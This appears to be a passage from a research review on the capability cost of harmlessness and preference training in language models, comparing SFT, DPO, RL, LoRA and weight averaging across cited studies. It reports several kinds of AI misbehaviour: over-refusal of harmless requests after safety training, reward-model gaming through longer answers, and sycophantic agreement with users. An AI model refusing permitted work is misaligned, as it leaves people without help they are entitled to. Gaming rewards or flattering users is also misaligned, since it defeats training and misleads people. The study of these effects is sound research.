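The reinforcement learning experiments in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* rewarded answers that a program could check. All correct answers earned the same reward, so the model gained nothing by moving away from the ones it already favoured. A learned reward model gives every answer a different score. In the earlier example, if it scored C slightly above A and B, maximising the reward without a KL penalty would eventually move nearly all the probability to C, just as SFT on C did. On-policy sampling would slow this but not prevent it.

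The reward scores can also be wrong. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) warns that strong optimisation against a reward model may not produce what people value, and may encourage a model to agree with users regardless of the truth. In ByteDance's training, the model sometimes earned higher rewards just by writing longer answers. OpenAI's plain PPO model lost more reading ability than its SFT model, even though PPO trains on the model's own answers. Mistral-Plus kept its benchmark scores, which fits the on-policy explanation. But the experiments with checkable rewards don't show that other PPO runs on human preferences would do the same.

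Some of the evidence concerns safety, mostly whether later training erases it. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks barely changed models' harmfulness scores, while SFT made them significantly worse. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as later fine-tuning moved RLHF models further from their starting point. For training models to be safe in the first place, *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning gave reasoning models a better balance of safety and reasoning than SFT did.

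On-policy training can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces, as *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) notes. This is a drawback for a base model with no safety training, which has to write some good responses to harmful requests by chance before a reward can make them more common. SFT can supply those responses from the start. A base model also lacks the protection of prior safety training, which can make harmful answers too rare for later reinforcement learning to reinforce.

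## What harmlessness training costs in knowledge, reasoning and conversation

Preference training with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons also lowered the average scores of two finished chat models on five ability tests, by 5.4 and 1.5 points. Scores fell more in mathematics and instruction-following than in factual knowledge. Training on helpfulness comparisons lowered the averages by about as much. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers used a twentieth of the data.

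Reasoning models can lose far more, mainly when SFT teaches them to refuse after almost no reasoning. Gentler training, or training on answers in the model's own words, prevents much of this. Over-refusal is harder to avoid because it appears after both SFT and reinforcement learning. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data reduces over-refusal but doesn't eliminate it.

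### DPO on each half of HH-RLHF

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They trained one copy of each model on 42,537 harmlessness pairs and another on 43,835 helpfulness pairs. Each run updated all the parameters and made three passes over the data at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. The table gives scores in percent before training and after training on each dataset. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

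| Test | Llama: before | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Qwen: before | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | 65.66 | 66.22 | 73.49 | 73.00 | 73.02 |
| ARC, challenge | 83.62 | 79.86 | 81.57 | 89.51 | 88.74 | 89.51 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 76.57 | 76.27 | 84.08 | 80.74 | 83.85 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | 74.12 | 70.68 | 76.37 | 73.53 | 70.38 |
| HumanEval | 66.46 | 60.98 | 62.80 | 84.15 | 84.15 | 79.27 |
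| Average | 76.86 | 71.44 | 71.51 | 81.52 | 80.03 | 79.21 |

Learning to be harmless does not seem to be especially damaging. Helpfulness training cost Llama almost exactly as much and Qwen somewhat more.

In Kim and colleagues' study, harmlessness training cut Llama's margin over guessing on MMLU by about 7% and Qwen's by about 1%. The Mistral base model lost almost a third of its margin when Thakkar and colleagues ran DPO on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs. Llama and Qwen had already been through SFT and further tuning, which may have made them less vulnerable, but the two studies also used different training settings. Kim and colleagues did not run SFT on the same pairs, so their results show how much a finished assistant loses from preference training, but not whether it would lose more from SFT.

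It is also unclear what the models gained in return. Kim and colleagues measured success by preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. On harmlessness pairs, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 53.9% for Llama and from 44.1% to 52.2% for Qwen; guessing would score 50%. Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so this measure favours shorter answers, which may explain why both models started below chance.

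Preference accuracy is also a poor match for the DPO loss, which depends on how far the gap between two answers has moved since training began. If the rejected answer starts 20 ahead in log-probability and training narrows its lead to 5, the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.693 to 0.201, but the pair still counts as a failure because the rejected answer remains more likely. The team did not test for toxicity or harmful compliance, so the training may have made the models safer by more or less than these numbers indicate.

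### Which pairs do the damage

Kim and colleagues looked for features of a preference pair that predict how much it will harm the model. The first is the reference margin, the gap between the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected answers before training:

$$\Delta p_{\text{ref}} = a(y_w) - a(y_l), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. When the margin is large and positive, the model already prefers the chosen answer, so training changes the parameters without teaching much. When it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong existing preference. The risk score counts both:

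$$s = \alpha\max(0,-\Delta p_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\alpha)\max(0,\Delta p_{\text{ref}})$$

For Llama the team set $\alpha$ to 0.25, so a margin of +0.4 has a risk of 0.30 and a margin of −0.4 has a risk of 0.10. They chose this weighting because positive margins did more damage in their experiments. Theory supports it only loosely, since DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, whatever its reference margin.

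The argument about length is more precise. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average change in log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected answers, $\bar r$ the mean of the two, $\Delta\ell$ the difference in length and $\bar\ell$ the average length. The margin that DPO tries to increase is then

$$\bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

Only the second term reflects a change in preference between the two texts. Suppose the chosen answer has 150 tokens, the rejected one has 50, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The total log-probability rises by 7.5 for the chosen answer and 2.5 for the rejected one, so the margin is 5, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If both answers had 100 tokens, the margin would be zero.

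The third feature is word overlap with the ability tests. The researchers represented each text by its word counts, with more weight on rare words (a method called TF-IDF), and computed

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G}\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

where $v_i$ represents the prompt and chosen answer of pair $i$, and $G$ is a sample of the ability data. They reasoned that pairs with similar vocabulary would change the same parameters as the abilities they wanted to protect.

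To test each feature, they sorted the pairs into five equal groups by risk and trained a separate copy of Llama on each group. Each cell below gives the points lost on the ability tests, then the points gained in preference accuracy.

| Risk group | Reference margin | Length difference | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
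| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The reference margin is the best predictor of lost ability. Training on the fifth of pairs with the most extreme margins lowered ability by 3.5 points, and the model learned the least from them, while training on the lowest-risk fifth barely lowered ability. Larger length differences also tended to go with larger losses, though less regularly. Word overlap did not predict lost ability, contrary to the argument about shared parameters, but pairs with high overlap produced smaller gains in preference accuracy. The gains in this experiment are closer to those of the full helpfulness run (3.8 points) than to those of the harmlessness run (8.7), so the pairs were probably mostly about helpfulness.

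### Better pairs or just fewer of them

The team's method, BALIGN, puts the three risk scores on a common scale, adds them up and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. For harmlessness, this leaves about 2,100 pairs and reduces training from about 1,000 updates to 50. The table compares this selection with a random 5% and with Selective DPO, an earlier method that keeps the pairs that are easiest for models to learn.

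| Harmlessness pairs used | Llama: points lost | Preference accuracy | Qwen: points lost | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 53.92 | 1.49 | 52.17 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 52.25 | 0.70 | 47.57 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 56.07 | 0.13 | 52.48 |
| Selective DPO's 5% | 5.41 | 55.78 | 3.42 | 53.02 |

For Llama, using less data accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Training on a random 5% of the pairs reduced the loss in average score by 4.34 points, and BALIGN's selection reduced it by another 0.15, about the effect of one HumanEval problem on the average. For Qwen, the random sample accounts for a little over half of the reduction. BALIGN has a clearer advantage in preference accuracy, where it slightly beat training on the full dataset. This makes sense because the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF is noisy.

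Training on fewer pairs doesn't always reduce the loss of capability, though. Llama lost as much with Selective DPO on 5% of the pairs as with ordinary DPO on all of them. The easy pairs that Selective DPO selects are often ones the model already ranks correctly, so this result fits the finding about reference margins.

On the helpfulness pairs, Llama lost 0.86 points and Qwen lost 0.38 with BALIGN, compared with 2.09 and 1.13 with a random sample. But 1.46 of the 2.09 points come from HumanEval, where the Llama model trained on the random sample solved 12 fewer problems than before training. Kim and colleagues also used part of the ability data to choose BALIGN's settings and to measure word overlap, which may have slightly improved its results.

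### Turning preference training up and down

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, varied the strength of preference training after it had finished. They first fine-tuned base models on the UltraChat dialogues. They then added one layer to each model and trained only that layer with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each new token, the finished model computes raw scores, or logits, both with the added layer and without it, and mixes the two:

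$$h = \lambda\,h_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{SFT}}$$

A strength $\lambda$ of 0 gives the SFT model, 1 gives the DPO model, and 2 exaggerates the difference between them. If the SFT model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the DPO model gives them 80% and 20%, the first token's probability is 71% at a strength of 0.5 and 91% at 2. Mixing logits this way approximates retraining with the KL penalty divided by $\lambda$.

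| Strength | Qwen2.5 7B: GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22 | 71.39 | 56.37 | 57.01 | 59.78 | 54.29 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 70.80 | 57.26 | 60.05 | 59.80 | 54.83 |
| 1 | 72.71 | 70.37 | 58.44 | 60.65 | 59.91 | 56.90 |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 70.03 | 59.59 | 57.92 | 60.04 | 59.98 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 69.31 | 61.05 | 54.74 | 60.01 | 61.07 |

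As the strength rose from 0 to 2, Qwen lost almost 17 points in mathematics but only 2 on MMLU. Llama's mathematics score rose at first and was only 2 points below its starting value at full strength. Both models became more truthful by this measure, whereas Li and colleagues found that truthfulness fell after training on HH-RLHF. The effects of preference training evidently depend on the model and the data. UltraFeedback rewards good answers in general, so these losses are not specific to harmlessness training. Some of Qwen's lost points may also come from a change in how it presents its solutions.

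As the strength of preference training increased from 0 to 2, Qwen's MT-Bench score rose from 7.43 to 8.51 for first replies but fell from 7.01 to 5.58 for follow-up replies, with another Qwen model as the judge. In one conversation, the model solved a puzzle about five parked cars and was then asked to list the car colours from last to first. It listed popular car colours instead, starting with black. When the researchers added "according to the above passage" to the question, it answered correctly, so it could still use the earlier text.

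The decline in the follow-up score seems to come from combining single-turn data with an adapter that changes only one layer. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to UltraFeedback, which contains only single-turn conversations. The data can't be the whole explanation, because DPO on the same data raised the score to 7.80 when it updated the entire model, and mixing that model's logits with the SFT model's at a strength of 2 raised it to 8.28. The decline also didn't occur in the 8B Llama model, whose score rose from 6.43 to 7.04. In Qwen, an extra pass of SFT on multi-turn dialogues largely prevented the decline, leaving a score of 7.06 at full strength.

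### Averaging the weights before and after

An earlier remedy mixes the models' weights instead of their logits. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared a wide range of methods for reducing the tax and found model averaging particularly effective. In its simplest form, each parameter becomes

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

where the two values come from the model before and after RLHF. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the abilities that RLHF had reduced included translation, reading comprehension and question answering. OpenAI's plain PPO model had lost ability on the same kinds of task.

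A refined version of averaging uses a different ratio for each part of the network, chosen to keep as much reward as possible for a given loss of ability. It improved this trade-off on models including Mistral 7B. Averaging produces one ordinary model, so it needs no extra compute or memory to run, while Zhu and colleagues' method needs twice the memory for stored context. ByteDance also averaged its long-answer model with Mistral Instruct, although this did more to fix repetitive writing than to restore lost knowledge. According to the survey, averaging reduces the loss of ability but doesn't eliminate it.

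### Refusal training for reasoning models

Harmlessness training can harm a reasoning model more because the model depends on long chains of intermediate steps. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied SFT to s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from a Qwen assistant. They used 1,000 harmful requests, five passes and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. They tested two versions of the data. In DirectRefusal, a short, fixed passage of reasoning came before each refusal. The other version came from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning before each answer.

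The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 30 competition problems (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and MATH-500, followed by the percentage of harmful requests that produced harmful answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
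| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the assistant it was built from. SafeChain harmed reasoning much less, but it also prevented far fewer harmful answers. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA with two other 32B reasoning models, except that SafeChain left one slightly more harmful than before.

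The size of the loss is probably due more to DirectRefusal than to safety training in general. All 1,000 examples show the model ending its reasoning almost immediately, and none shows it solving a problem. A model that learns to do the same will do badly in mathematics even if it hasn't forgotten any of the mathematics it knew.

### Keeping the answers close to the model's own

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source of the training text matters. Before SFT, they had the target model rewrite the reasoning and answers in its own words. They kept the original text when the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions.

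The smaller s1.1-7B was trained on three safety datasets, with the same settings for original and rewritten text. Before this training, its average reasoning score was 57.8%, and it answered 38.3% of harmful requests safely. Each cell below gives the reasoning score, then the share of safe answers.

| Dataset | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 / 99.5 | 48.7 / 96.3 |
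| STAR-1 | 40.7 / 98.4 | 44.1 / 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 / 98.4 | 42.3 / 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss on DirectRefusal and more than half on R1-ACT, but only a fifth on STAR-1. This supports the view that SFT causes less forgetting when the training answers resemble what the model would write itself. Rewriting may also have lengthened DirectRefusal's very short reasoning, which could explain part of the benefit on that dataset.

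The safety scores depend heavily on the test. On requests from BeaverTails, the model trained on R1-ACT still gave harmful answers 40% of the time, with either version of the text. Much of the training may also have been unnecessary, since the model gave safe answers to 98.2% of harmful requests after training on ten examples from STAR-1, the same share as with 1,000. Xie and colleagues infer that the model could already identify harmful requests and only needed training to act on that ability.

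### Changing fewer directions in the weights

Restricting how SFT can change the weights is another way to protect reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal changed most layers in roughly 40 to 100 independent directions, although earlier research suggested that refusal depends on only a few. LoRA limits the number of directions by adding the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix:

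$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the maximum number of directions, and $\alpha$ scales the change. At rank 1, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The experiments used three of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Rank-1 fine-tuning made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their scores in mathematics, science and programming close to the original, with slight drops in a few cases. Changing only 16 of the middle layers was often enough. The safety tests used only harmful requests, so they didn't measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones.

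LoRA's benefit did not carry over to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which changing the weights in unneeded directions does less harm when the ability being preserved is spread over many directions. They argue that reasoning is such an ability and instruction-following is not. If they are right, LoRA would not remove the cost of harmlessness training for ordinary chat models. The large losses that Thakkar and colleagues found with QLoRA fit this prediction.

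A result from Xie and colleagues seems to conflict with the main finding. Fine-tuning s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA did not improve its safety. But its scores on five tests, including one with more than 12,000 questions, match the original model's to the last decimal. A mistake in loading the model or reporting its scores seems more likely than a real failure, especially as the same settings worked with rewritten text.

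### Preferences and rewards instead of examples

*Beyond SFT* includes the closest comparison of the methods on the same reasoning models. One pair of runs used the R2D-R1 dataset, one with SFT and the other with contrastive pivot optimisation, a preference method unrelated to the CPO in Saeidi and colleagues' study. Another pair used STAR-1, one with SFT on its answers and the other with reinforcement learning on its prompts. In the reinforcement learning run, a general-purpose reward model scored the trained model's answers.

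The table gives refusal rates on AIR-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and an average of the four reasoning scores. All figures are percentages.

| Data and method | DeepSeek distilled 7B: refusals | Reasoning | Qwen3 8B: refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 26 | 54.5 | 40 | 67.7 |
| R2D-R1, SFT | 41 | 50.6 | 43 | 59.9 |
| R2D-R1, preferences | 41 | 52.0 | 55 | 64.9 |
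| STAR-1, SFT | 59 | 54.5 | 51 | 68.1 |
| STAR-1, reinforcement learning | 66 | 55.9 | 58 | 68.5 |

On each dataset, the alternative to SFT preserved reasoning better and made the model at least as safe. This is some of the best evidence for the ByteDance view, though it concerns reasoning models that had already been trained. The choice of data mattered more than the method. SFT on STAR-1 preserved more reasoning ability than preference training on R2D-R1, with no average loss.

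That last result contrasts with the 17 points that s1.1-7B lost after SFT on STAR-1. The models differ, and so do the learning rates. *Beyond SFT* used $5\times10^{-6}$, while Xie and colleagues used a rate ten times higher. A large safety tax may therefore be partly due to a high learning rate.

The paper also suggests why reinforcement learning might preserve reasoning. It reports the 7B model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, after words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where reasoning often changes direction. On mathematics problems, average entropy was 3.12 before training, 2.73 after SFT and 3.00 after reinforcement learning, so SFT seems to have made the model explore less. But the SFT model scored slightly higher on those problems than the original, so exploring less did no visible harm there.

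*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage for reinforcement learning. It compared the STAR-1 model with PPO and GRPO, which used a single reward for whether an answer was safe. Each cell gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, followed by the average safety score.

| DeepSeek distilled model | SFT on STAR-1 | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
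| 1.5B | 43.5 / 78 | 44.1 / 78 | 44.2 / 79 |
| 7B | 61.5 / 83 | 62.1 / 84 | 61.8 / 79 |
| 14B | 68.7 / 87 | 72.2 / 76 | 72.5 / 82 |

Before safety training, the three models averaged 45.9, 65.5 and 73.4 on the ability tests. On-policy training with PPO and GRPO, using a reward that scored only safety, lowered the 7B model's average by between 3 and 4 points, nearly as much as SFT did. At 14B, PPO and GRPO preserved much more ability, but the models were also less safe.

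Sun and colleagues try to prevent this by training on safety and reasoning together and correcting updates that conflict. If $g_s$ is the safety gradient and $g_r$ the reasoning gradient, they replace the former with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\,g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

The formula changes the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, and then it removes the part that opposes reasoning. For example, if $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-3,4)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(0,4)$.

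With the 7B model, the full method scored 64.8 on ability and 93 on safety, better than SFT, PPO or GRPO on both. The paper describes it as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", but the 7B model still lost 6 points on one of the two programming tests. The correction protects only the reasoning tasks in the training mix, and only to a first approximation. Removing the correction lowered the MATH-500 score by 2.5 points and the score on that programming test by 1.2, so the other parts of the method probably contributed too.

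### Refusing harmless requests

A model can score well on ability tests such as mathematics and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. Sun and colleagues measured this kind of over-refusal in the 7B model with three sets of harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each version refused and the average percentage of safe answers on two sets of harmful requests.

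| Safety training | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 8 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 0 | 0 | 6 | 59.3 |
| R1-ACT | 39 | 35 | 73 | 78.8 |
| STAR-1 | 30 | 24 | 51 | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61 | 44 | 89 | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² without harmless requests | 42 | 36 | 65 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless requests | 10 | 18 | 39 | 96.1 |

SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning. Without harmless requests in its training data, it refused 48% of the harmless test requests on average. The four datasets above it in the table are for SFT, and two of them produced less over-refusal. Training on the model's own answers may preserve its abilities, but it doesn't teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

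Adding harmless requests to the training data more than halved the average refusal rate on such requests, to 22%, and lowered the share of safe answers by only 3 percentage points. The added examples reward the model for checking whether a request is harmful, concluding that it isn't, and giving a useful answer. They came from the FalseReject dataset, which also supplied one of the three tests, but refusals fell on the other two as well. The model still refused more than four times as many harmless requests as it did before safety training.

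The mix of training examples matters for SFT too. In Xie and colleagues' tests, s1.1-7B answered every harmless XSTest request before training and only about half after SFT on DirectRefusal or STAR-1. After training on all of R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests, it answered 81%. After training on ten R1-ACT examples, all with harmful requests, it answered 44%. In Sun and colleagues' tests, however, R1-ACT caused more over-refusal than STAR-1, so a dataset that works well on one model may not on another.

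These figures come from reasoning models, and evidence from ordinary chat models is more limited. Chat models over-refused both after Bianchi and colleagues' SFT and in Anthropic's early RLHF work. Anthropic's models were trained without human-written demonstrations, so leaving out the supervised stage is not enough to prevent over-refusal.
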